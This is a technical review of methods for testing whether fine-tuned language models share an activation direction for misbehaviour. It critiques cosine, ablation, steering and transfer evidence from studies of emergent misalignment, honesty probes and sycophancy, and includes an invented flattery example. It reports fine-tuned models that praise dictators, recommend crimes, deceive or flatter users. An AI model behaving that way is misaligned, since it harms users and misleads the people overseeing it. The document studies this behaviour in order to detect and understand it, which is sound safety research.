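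Leaving each model out of its own mean seems like a solution, but it changes nothing. If $\bar v$ is the mean of all *k* directions, subtracting the mean of the others from $v_i$ gives

$$v_i-\frac{k\bar v-v_i}{k-1}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(v_i-\bar v).$$

This vector has the same direction as before and is slightly longer, so every cosine stays the same. The group mean also contains any behavioural axis that all the models share, so subtracting the mean would remove what the researcher is looking for.

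### A fine-tuning signature and an honesty direction

Individual training runs also have their own effects. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned five models with low-rank adaptation, once on correct answers and once on plausible but wrong ones. The "honesty direction" is the difference between the activations of the two versions. Because both versions had the same training, most of the drift they share cancels out.

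As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell A's activations from B's with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. A near-perfect probe for honesty could therefore be detecting which training run an activation came from. Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the training-run signal, because the direction from A to B had a mean absolute cosine of only 0.016 to 0.048 with the honesty direction.

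Despite the low cosine, the honesty direction could still be nothing more than the difference between two training runs. The difference between A and B is specific to those runs, so there is no reason to expect it to resemble the difference between another pair. The comparison is also a poor test for drift that all the fine-tunes share, because subtracting B from A cancels it.

Other results leave the question open. Removing the A–B signature raised the honesty probe's log-loss, an error measure that accounts for confidence, by 3.7% to 23.4%, so the signals overlapped a little. In four of the five models, the probe's AUC was already 1.000, so a change in AUC was unlikely to reveal any dependence on the signature. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. Adding the direction to the honest models changed the number of wrong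 answers only slightly and inconsistently, and often produced incoherent text.

Repeating the training would be a more direct test. If the difference between honest and dishonest models reflects the training content, it should point the same way in a second pair trained with different random seeds, whereas a difference specific to each run should not. Zolfaghari trained the honest and dishonest versions of Gemma-2-2B with three seeds and reports how well probes worked for each seed, but not the cosines between the honesty directions from different seeds.

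## Emergent misalignment: a shared direction and the tests of it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Other researchers then produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues claimed that models fine-tuned on such different datasets converge on nearly the same direction. They supported this claim with cosines and with an experiment in which they took a direction from one fine-tuned model and removed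 it from another, which then gave far fewer misaligned answers.

### One direction in several fine-tunes

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 48 layers and 5,120-dimensional hidden states, on bad medical advice. They used a rank-32 adapter on each of the 336 weight matrices in its layers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

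The direction at each layer was the mean activation over all tokens of misaligned answers minus the mean over all tokens of aligned answers. For layers 12 to 31, adding a layer's direction to the original chat model's activations at that layer induced misalignment. At the most effective layers, in the middle of the network, up to 50% of the answers were misaligned.

For ablation, they used directions from a smaller fine-tune on medical advice, with only nine rank-one adapters. If $\hat v$ is a direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation *h* with

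$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

which has no component along $\hat v$. Removing each layer's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, and using a single direction instead lowered it to 1%. They then removed a single direction from this medical model in a fine-tune on extreme-sports advice with the full 336 adapters. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

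Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who dispute the conclusion in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the directions from different fine-tunes had cosines mostly above 0.8. One or two dominant dimensions could produce such values, and at least one smaller Qwen2.5 model has very strong ones. The fall to 4.5% is harder to dismiss, because removing something irrelevant to the model's answers would not have changed them.

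Directions with a high cosine could still produce different behaviour. Soligo and colleagues also computed separate directions from only the answers about gender, medicine or money. These had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction. Steering with the gender direction could make every misaligned answer sexist, which the general direction did not do.

### How a cosine of 0.04 can go with the same behaviour

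A single rank-one adapter is enough to induce emergent misalignment. Its matrices *A* and *B* are each a single vector, so it adds $(A\cdot x)\,B$ to the layer's output, where *x* is the input to the adapted matrix. Because the adapter adds a multiple of the same vector *B* at every token, *B* acts as a steering vector. Soligo and colleagues found that *B* had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, although both cause misalignment.

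They suggest two explanations. One is that both vectors may contain the same effective component, plus much that is irrelevant to misalignment. If that component made up 20% of each vector's length and the remainders were unrelated, the cosine would be only 0.2², or 0.04, even though the two vectors would have the same effect on the answers.

The other possibility is that different components produce the same result in later layers. Suppose a later layer responds only to the sum of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) then has the same effect, although the two vectors are perpendicular. In general, if a matrix *J* approximates how later layers respond to small changes, two vectors *u* and *v* have similar effects when *Ju* and *Jv* are similar. The cosine between *u* and *v* does not determine whether *Ju* and *Jv* are similar.

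Soligo and colleagues found some support for both. In a model whose only adapter was at layer 24, removing the difference-of-means direction from *B* lowered misalignment by 30%. The removed component made up only 0.16% (0.04²) of *B*'s squared length, so a component's size can be a very poor guide to its effect. Removing random components of the same size would show how much of the 30% is noise. To test for later convergence, they steered with each vector separately and compared the resulting changes in later activations. These changes had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors, but more than four fifths of their squared length was still unshared.

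Removing the direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 lowered misalignment by 76%, much more than removing it from *B*. All the earlier layers have their original weights, so the larger effect probably comes from removing activation that the chat model itself produces along the direction. An ablation that lowers misalignment may therefore be removing activation that fine-tuning did not add.

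### What ablation and transfer tests need

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the component of a model's activations along a direction, and steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. A transfer test repeats ablation or steering in a model that was not used to extract the direction. Unlike cosine similarity, all three tests measure behaviour, but a positive result still needs controls.

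The most common control is to ablate a random direction. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or 0.02%, so ablating it hardly changes the activation. If the behavioural direction holds 5%, ablating it removes 256 times as much. The model's answers might change after any disturbance of that size.

Removing a usage-matched control direction takes away as much activation as removing the behavioural direction $\hat v$. A researcher can build one by mixing a random direction from the span of the leading principal directions with a random direction from the rest of the space. The researcher keeps the mixture perpendicular to $\hat v$ and adjusts the proportions until the average squared projection of the activations $h$ onto the mixture equals the average of $(h\cdot\hat v)^2$.

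To test whether the dominant coordinates contribute to misalignment, a researcher can split the direction into two parts, one with its entries in those coordinates and one with the rest, then scale each part to length 1 and ablate each separately. If only ablating the dominant part lowers misalignment, the behaviour depends on a few coordinates, and a high cosine that comes from them is meaningful. If only ablating the remainder lowers it, the dominant coordinates raised the cosine without contributing to the behaviour, perhaps because they have little effect on later layers. Each part needs its own usage-matched control, since ablating the dominant part may remove far more activation than ablating the remainder.

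Setting the projection to zero can also mislead, because zero may not be neutral. Suppose larger projections mean more misalignment, and the average is −20 in the chat model and −12 in a misaligned fine-tune. Ablation sets the projection to 0, which moves the fine-tune further towards misalignment. Setting it to the chat model's average of −20 would undo the change that fine-tuning made.

The researcher must also check coherence. An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so an intervention that garbles the output lowers the misalignment rate. For a transfer test, as for a cosine, a natural baseline is the original chat model's direction. This direction might work just as well as the transferred one, since Soligo and colleagues take the successful transfer as a sign that fine-tuning uses directions already present in the chat model.

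### Directions from different training data

Li and colleagues argue that the cosines above 0.8 came from datasets that resemble one another. The medical, financial and sports data all show people asking for advice and getting bad answers. Li and colleagues extracted directions from fine-tunes on other kinds of data, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets in another format, for example by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice.

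Two other studies compare similar directions. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) used six fine-tunes and contrasted harmful with harmless answers to 350 questions. An unreviewed 2025 draft by Hunter compared steering vectors from six fine-tunes by different groups. Hunter's draft is a separate project from the later study of 24 trait fine-tunes.

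| Study | Base model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and its rewriting as code | 0.46 |
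| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical, financial and sports advice | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Legal and security advice | 0.81 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice with legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice, two separate fine-tunes | 0.85 |
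| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Financial and sports advice | 0.75 |
| Hunter | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical advice and profanity | −0.24 |

The values from Li and colleagues and from Weckauff and colleagues are averages over layers.

The low cosines are evidence against the simplest version of the dominant-dimension explanation. If a large coordinate entered every direction with the same sign, whatever the training data, every pair would have a clearly positive cosine, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code do not. A dominant coordinate that responds to format could still produce both the high values and the low ones. Massive activations often occur at full stops and newlines, and the difference in how often these tokens appear in misaligned and aligned answers might depend on whether the model was trained on advice or code.

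Noise could also lower some of these cosines. Changing the format alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, so some directions probably rest on few misaligned examples. If two estimates of the medical direction agreed at 0.95 but two estimates of its code version agreed at only 0.5, correcting for noise would raise the cosine between the two directions from 0.46 to about 0.67. The same correction could not turn −0.04 into a high value unless the insecure-code direction is almost entirely noise. Split-half agreement would show how much noise affects these cosines, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

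The cosines that Weckauff and colleagues found fit the idea that format matters, since the legal and security data also consist of advice, but not the idea that similar directions mean similar characters. When asked which of two descriptions fitted them better, the models trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the description of a misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of runs. The legal and security models always chose the description of an aligned AI, although they gave a harmful answer to over 90% of the questions at least once in ten attempts. Yet their directions for harmful answers had cosines of about 0.7 with the medical model's.

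Part of the similarity in this study may come from the questions, since all the models answered the same 350. If the same questions tended to draw harmful answers from each model, the directions would all reflect the topics of those questions. This could also help explain why probes trained on one model's answers detected harmful answers above chance in every other model. A probe trained on the original chat model would be a useful baseline here too.

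Format cannot explain all of Hunter's results. The medical direction had near-zero or negative cosines with the financial and sports directions, even though all three datasets consist of advice. The difference may be specific to Llama or come from the method. Hunter took each vector from the layer where steering worked best, so some cosines are between vectors from different layers.

The steering results in the draft are more informative. Vectors from the profanity model and a model trained on malicious data were 57% to 64% effective on the advice models, but vectors from the advice models were only 12% to 15% effective on those two models. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. However, the draft is not a firm basis for a broader conclusion, because it describes the directions both as having a dominant shared component and as coming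 from wholly independent mechanisms.

### An ablation that raised misalignment

Li and colleagues also ran a transfer test in Olmo-3.1-32B. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 4.48% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. Ablating this model's own misalignment direction, taken from layer 32, lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. They conclude that fine-tuning may not converge on the same direction for all training data.

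The result shows that a direction from one misaligned model can fail badly in another with the same base. It is weaker evidence about what the insecure-code direction represents. If the medical model's projection on that direction is normally well below zero, setting it to zero by ablation would push the model towards misalignment even if the direction had the same meaning in both models. Setting the projection to the original chat model's average instead would test this. The comparison also has no random or usage-matched directions, so a general disturbance could have caused the increase.

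In another test, Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the test questions or paraphrased them, which changed how harmful the answers were. The projection on the misalignment direction predicted these changes unreliably, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the base model's activations did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. Training on harmfulness scores gave it an advantage, but the comparison shows that a direction which lowers the average rate of misalignment may still be a poor predictor of which prompts will cause it.

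Their own explanation is that misalignment spreads to prompts that the base model represents as similar to the training data. Across 12 fine-tunes, prompts further from the average training prompt drew less harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73. But they measured distance with raw cosine, which has the same weaknesses for prompts as for directions. In the Gemma-3-27B model trained on insecure code, activations had an average length of about 62,000 and cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. Replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation, because straight-line distance mostly tracked the length of the activations.

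### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf looked for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on harmful data. Nadaf had the model generate a response under a neutral prompt, then ran the model on that response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The response was identical both times, so its length and punctuation cannot explain the difference in activations. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four leading directions of difference in each domain as a "persona subspace".

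To compare two subspaces, Nadaf averaged the squared cosines of the angles between them, which gives 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over pairs of domains was 0.513. Random four-dimensional subspaces would give 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so Nadaf describes the overlap as 657 times the chance level. This chance level assumes that all directions are equally likely, as 1/√*d* does. Contrasts in writing style gave an overlap of 0.801 and contrasts in topic gave 0.455, so large overlaps seem to be normal for contrasts between prompts in this model.

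There is better evidence that persona differs from style. Nadaf combined the domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for persona and another for style, and their overlap was only 0.182. That amounts to about 1.5 of the eight dimensions, and only the first one or two of the eight cosines were sizeable. One or two dominant directions that appear in every contrast would produce this pattern, but so would a real link between reckless advice and a certain style of writing.

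Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while projecting a four-dimensional persona subspace out of the activations at three layers. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original chat model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning lowered misalignment by 36%, with an interval from 17% to 52%. The fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce misaligned answers, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

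Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspaces used as controls were not matched to the persona subspace for the share of activation removed. Four random directions hold about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace may hold far more. The projection during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, as adherence to the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Damage to the model's ordinary assistant character is a less likely cause, because the result stayed at 0% when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to a direction for that character.

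Nadaf also compared how fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations. After removing a common component, Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between the shifts. Random adapters of the same form gave 0.11, about eight times the 0.014 expected for random directions. But random adapters would not reproduce fine-tuning drift, and all three datasets consist of advice, so the 0.90 similarity does not rule out Li and colleagues' objection.

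### Attention heads in three fine-tunes

Shared directions would be more convincing if the same parts of each model produced them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for such parts in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tune into the base model and measured how much this raised the cosine between the base model's activation at layer 23 and the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

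Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were a random choice from the 368 candidates, the expected number in common would be about 0.001, so the overlap is not a coincidence. It may still reflect the method, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. This would tend to make the directions similar, and therefore the head rankings too. The score is also a raw cosine, so heads that write to a dominant coordinate could rank too high or too low.

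Then, while each fine-tuned model generated answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
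| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall in any of the three models. The selected heads beat all ten random sets in each model, but with only ten sets, the *p*-value for one model cannot be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The random sets also have the same weakness as random directions. Haseeb and Tahir selected heads whose changes in output moved the model towards the direction, and a random head's output may have changed much less. A stricter control would use random heads whose outputs had changed by a similar amount.

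Swapping the three shared heads between fine-tunes gave further evidence. When one model received another's outputs for these heads, it recovered on average 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on its preference for misaligned answers. The test used fixed answers rather than new ones, and Haseeb and Tahir claim only that the heads are partly interchangeable. In a fourth model, which they trained on good medical advice, replacing the medical model's five heads changed the preference very little. They do not report which heads rank highest in that model. If the same three did, that would mean fine-tuning on advice changes these heads whether the advice is good or bad.

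### Controls with the same prompts

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran more controls of this kind in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that induce emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with aligned answers, using the same settings and random seed. Misalignment hardly rose in the controls, so the prompts and fine-tuning alone are not enough to cause it.

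The study measures behaviour rather than directions, but paired fine-tunes like these would also help test whether the directions converge. A researcher could subtract the good-advice model's activations from the bad-advice model's on the same texts, and do the same for each other dataset. This would cancel much of the effect of topic, format and fine-tuning drift, without the shared error that using a single control for every dataset would introduce. If the medical and financial directions still had a cosine near 0.8, their common format would be unlikely to explain it.

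Domingues and colleagues also show that a single misalignment rate can miss much of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. They measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on these questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Soligo and colleagues and Li and colleagues both judged their ablations with questions from this original evaluation, so ablating a direction could remove misalignment by that measure and leave some forms of it intact.

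### The cosines without dominant dimensions

None of the studies discussed here reports its misalignment cosines after deleting dominant dimensions, standardising the coordinates or whitening the activations. Nadaf's removal of a common component comes closest, but that component is not necessarily a dominant dimension. It is therefore unclear how much of the reported similarity comes from a few dimensions, and the answer would affect both sides of the dispute.

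If the cosines between advice models fell sharply, their agreement would lie mostly in the dominant dimensions. For example, if two directions matched exactly in the dominant coordinates, and those coordinates held 70% of each direction's squared length, the overall cosine would be 0.8 even if the cosine on all the other coordinates were only 0.33. The successful transfer from the medical model to the sports model would still be valid. The next step would be to repeat the transfer with the direction's dominant part and its remainder separately, to find out which of them lowers misalignment.

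If the cosines between advice models stayed high after correction, possible explanations would still include the models' common format, drift and a distinction already present in the original chat model. Matched controls and a comparison with the chat model's own direction would distinguish these explanations, but correcting the cosine further would not.

Correcting for dominant coordinates could also raise the near-zero cosines between the advice and insecure-code directions, because a dominant coordinate with opposite signs in the two directions hides similarity elsewhere. If such a coordinate held 30% of each direction's squared length, a cosine of −0.04 would correspond to 0.37 on the remaining coordinates. A rise that large would weaken Li and colleagues' case against a shared direction. If the cosines stayed near zero, their case would be stronger, although the two directions could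 still have similar effects in later layers, as the rank-one adapter shows.

Deleting coordinates and standardising would require little new work, since the directions already exist, but whitening the 5,120 coordinates of Qwen2.5-14B would probably require tens of thousands of answers.

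## A procedure for testing a claimed shared direction

Each published case used some of the available controls but not others. For example, Pandey shuffled labels but did not report split-half agreement, and Li and colleagues ran a transfer test but had no usage-matched direction for comparison. Researchers can combine these controls into one procedure, starting with those that take the least work, because an early result can make the more demanding ones unnecessary.

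### The steps in order

Most steps reuse the same activations, so the researcher should save them for every text and layer in each fine-tune and the base model. For 400 texts, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each, the activations take up about 105 megabytes per model.

Inspecting each coordinate's contribution to the cosine takes seconds and needs only the directions. The researcher then deletes the largest coordinates, compares the result with random deletions, and standardises, which requires running the base model on some ordinary text. Whitening needs several times as many activations as there are dimensions. If the cosine collapses after deletion, the researcher can drop the claim that the directions agree broadly. If it also collapses when the researcher re-extracts the directions without the tokens that have massive activations, no similarity remains to explain. Otherwise,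 the remaining claim is that a few coordinates carry the behaviour, which the researcher can test directly by ablation.

Computing the permutation null and split-half agreement from the saved activations takes minutes. If the cosine falls within the null and split-half agreement is high, the researcher has a reason to stop. If agreement is low, the researcher needs more texts before drawing any conclusion.

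Training each control fine-tune takes as much compute as training one of the models under study. This can be very little. For example, Hunter and colleagues trained their Qwen3.5 models on 50 examples per trait, in a single pass of about seven updates. If the control directions are as similar to the behavioural directions as the behavioural directions are to each other, the cosine similarity between the behavioural directions is not evidence of a shared behaviour.

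Transfer tests require generating and judging many answers. Four fine-tunes form 12 ordered pairs, and both orders need testing because a direction can transfer from one fine-tune to another but not back. Testing one transferred direction and ten usage-matched ones for each pair, with 200 answers per direction, requires 26,400 answers. Swapping the outputs of attention heads between fine-tunes, as Haseeb and Tahir did, is an alternative that does not require ablating a direction.

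A researcher who only wants to know whether a direction works in another model can go straight to the transfer test. Tsatsos recommends the same for probes, because the angle between two models' directions poorly predicted whether his probes still worked. The transfer test is worth running even when the cosine is low, since nearly perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

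The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for the whole cosine. The last column marks the explanations that a control cannot separate because they predict the same result.

| Control | Dominant dimensions | Fine-tuning drift | Shared behavioural axis | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the largest coordinates | Most of the cosine | Small part of the cosine | Small part of the cosine | Drift and axis |
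| Deleting, standardising or whitening | Cosine falls to near zero | Little change | Little change | Drift and axis |
| Permutation null | Cosine within the null | Cosine above the null | Cosine above the null | Drift and axis |
| Split-half agreement | Low if the large entries are noise | High | High | Drift and axis |
| Control fine-tunes | Controls equally similar | Controls equally similar | Controls less similar | Dominance and drift |
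| Ablation in the same model | No more effect than a matched direction | No more effect than a matched direction | Behaviour weakens | Dominance and drift |
| Transfer test | No more effect than a matched direction | No more effect than a matched direction | Behaviour weakens in the other fine-tunes | Dominance and drift |

No control separates all three explanations. The calculations on saved activations, such as deleting coordinates, shuffling labels and measuring split-half agreement, can rule out dominant dimensions, but a cosine produced by drift would pass all of them. Control fine-tunes and interventions can identify a behavioural axis, but if they find none, they don't show whether dominant dimensions or drift produced the cosine. A convincing case therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

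Real cases can differ from these predictions. If the texts that show the behaviour have more line breaks than the others, a dominant coordinate that responds to line breaks will pass the permutation test and give high split-half agreement. Drift can also change behaviour by itself. Ablating the direction in the control fine-tunes would reveal this, because the behaviour would weaken there too. Model-difference directions have no behaviour labels to shuffle, so testing them depends more on the control fine-tunes.

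### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes four copies of a base model, A to D, to flatter users, each on a different dataset. It also trains two controls, E and F, on prompts from the same datasets with candid answers. In each model, the team subtracts the mean activation on 200 candid replies from the mean on 200 flattering ones, using different replies for each model. The behavioural directions from A to D have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.85.

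| Average cosine | Pairs among A, B and C | Pairs of D with A, B or C | Pairs that include a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three largest coordinates deleted | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Estimate without the part shared with controls | 0.50 | 0 | – |

Three coordinates account for 60% of each direction's squared length. They have the same signs in all six models because the flattering replies contain more line breaks. Deleting them lowers the average cosine similarity over the six behavioural pairs from 0.85 to 0.625, while deleting three random coordinates leaves it at 0.85. Standardising the coordinates instead of deleting them gives an average of 0.61.

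The team then shuffles the labels 500 times and recomputes the average cosine each time. The 95th percentile of these averages is 0.78 with all coordinates and 0.05 without the three largest, so the raw result is only slightly above chance and the corrected one is far above it. Without those three coordinates, split-half agreement is 0.85 in every model, or 0.92 after adjusting for the full sample size, so noise can't explain why D's cosines are only 0.50.

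The controls' cosines are also 0.50, both with the behavioural models and with each other. If 0.50 is the share of squared length that all six models have in common, solving the formula for a shared component gives the cosine of what remains:

$$\rho=\frac{0.75-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.50$$

for pairs among A, B and C, and 0 for pairs that include D. The common part could be drift or a distinction inherited from the base model. The base model's own direction has a cosine of 0.30 with each of the others, so it accounts for only about 9% of their squared length, and most of the common part is drift.

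For the transfer test, the team takes A's direction, deletes the three large coordinates and subtracts the average of the two controls. It then sets each model's projection on the resulting direction to the base model's average. The rate of flattering answers falls from 60% to 22% in A, from 55% to 27% in B and from 58% to 29% in C, but only from 62% to 58% in D. Usage-matched directions lower the rate by at most five percentage points in any model, and ablating the three large coordinates has no more effect than ablating their matched controls. A direction built from D in the same way lowers D's rate to 25%.

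Of the average cosine of 0.85, 0.60 comes from the dominant coordinates, 0.20 from the part shared with the controls, and 0.05 from a direction for flattery. Only the last part has a clear effect on flattery, and only three of the four fine-tunes (A, B and C) share it. The team can claim a shared direction for those three, but D flatters users in some other way.

### Six cosines from four models

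A set of *k* models has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise cosines, so the 276 cosines that Hunter and colleagues report come from only 24 models. Each model appears in *k* − 1 pairs, so one unusual model, like D, lowers several cosines at once. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes an average look more certain than it is.

With few models, a researcher can leave out one at a time and recompute the average. If $\theta_i$ is the average without model *i* and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of these values, the jackknife standard error is

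$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

In the invented example, the average cosine is 0.75 without D and 0.58 without any one of the others. The standard error is 0.125, but it would be 0.056 if the six cosines were independent. With more models, one can also bootstrap by repeatedly drawing *k* models with replacement and recomputing the average. The bootstrap has to exclude pairs of copies of the same model, because their cosine is always 1. Four models allow only 35 distinct samples, too few for a reliable interval.

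To test whether the behavioural fine-tunes resemble one another more than expected by chance, the researcher can shuffle which models count as controls. There are 15 ways to divide the six models into four behavioural models and two controls, so the *p*-value cannot be lower than 1/15, or 0.067. In the example it is 0.2, because swapping D for either control gives the same average. A third control would allow 35 divisions and a *p*-value as low as 0.029.

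The same principle applies to texts. Nadaf treats each prompt, rather than each answer, as the unit of inference because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the cosines

Researchers often compute a cosine at every layer and report the highest. If the layers were independent, at least one of 32 would exceed its own 95th percentile by chance 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

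Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by repeating the selection on shuffled data. They work with measures of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, and their method has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, *T*.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, using the same shuffle at every layer. Recompute all the similarities and keep the new maximum.
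3. Repeat step 2 at least 200 times. The *p*-value is the share of all the maxima, including *T*, that are at least as high as *T*.
4. Take the 95th percentile of all the maxima as a threshold τ, and report the calibrated score

$$\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The calibrated score is 0 at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because in simulations with unrelated data, scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers.

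Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine a claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with captions. Linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after. For a measure of whether the two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Every pair of models was still more similar than chance, so calibration removed much of the trend in overall similarity but did not remove the similarity itself. The calibration corrected for the models' width, which inflates some of these measures, as well as for layer selection, so layer selection was not the only cause of the original trend.

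For directions, the researcher shuffles the behaviour labels instead of the order of the inputs, recomputes the directions at every layer and keeps the highest cosine. If the 0.78 and 0.05 in the invented example already allow for a search over layers, the raw cosine of 0.85 has a calibrated score of 0.32, and the cosine of 0.625 after deletion has a score of 0.61. If several texts share a template or a prompt, the shuffles must preserve those groups, because the method is based on the assumption that shuffled items are interchangeable.

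The cosine can also depend on which token position the researcher chooses. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares steering directions from two datasets in Llama-3.3-70B and reports a cosine of 0.68 at the final token and 0.61 at the one before it, but between −0.27 and 0 at the nine earlier positions. The final token also gave the best separation within each dataset, so a researcher could have chosen it without looking at the cosines.

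That kind of rule avoids much of the problem. Tsatsos, who chose his layers in this way, got similar results with one fixed layer per model family. The null should also repeat any other search over settings, such as the number of deleted coordinates or the ridge size in whitening.

### Seeds, datasets and base models

Training the same model on the same data with several random seeds shows whether a direction is repeatable. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained matrices to predict how three methods of adapting a prompt change a model's activations. Matrices for the same method had cosines of 0.61 to 0.76 across seeds, while those for different methods had cosines of 0.24 to 0.57. Correcting for the variation between seeds raises the 0.57 to about 0.79. Without several seeds, 0.57 would look like a much larger difference between methods. Hunter and colleagues used one seed per training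 run, so some of the differences between their directions may be specific to the runs.

Agreement between seeds does not show that a direction is independent of the training data. Testing that requires datasets that differ in more than topic. Li and colleagues argue that the shared format of three bad-advice datasets raises the cosines. If so, the three datasets provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

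Fine-tunes of one base model cannot show that a result holds for other base models, however many seeds and datasets a study uses. Nadaf, for example, notes that all the results on the persona subspace come from one model. To test that a result holds more widely, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with other base models and compare the conclusions.

Researchers can also compare behaviour, which they can measure on the same scale in every model. Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis of 19 traits separately in three models and found three factors in each. The cosine between a factor in one model and the average of the matching factors in the other two was always at least 0.92. When they shuffled each trait's scores independently, the 95th percentile of this cosine was 0.58. For random directions in 19 dimensions, the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine is about 0.44. The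 shuffled value is probably higher partly because the analysis also searches for the best match between factors in the shuffled data.

### What to report

Other researchers can check a claimed shared direction if the paper reports:

- the base model, data, seed and training settings for every fine-tune and control, and how often each one shows the behaviour
- how the researchers computed the directions, including the texts, token positions and layers, the rule for choosing them, and the results for the alternatives they tried
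- every pairwise cosine, including those with the controls and, for a difference of means, the base model's own direction
- the same cosines after deleting the largest coordinates, after deleting random ones, and after standardising, plus the number of reference activations and the ridge for any whitening
- what the permutation test shuffled, how many times, and an exact *p*-value
- the split-half agreement of each direction, and whether the halves differ in texts, topics or templates
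- an uncertainty estimate that treats the model as the unit
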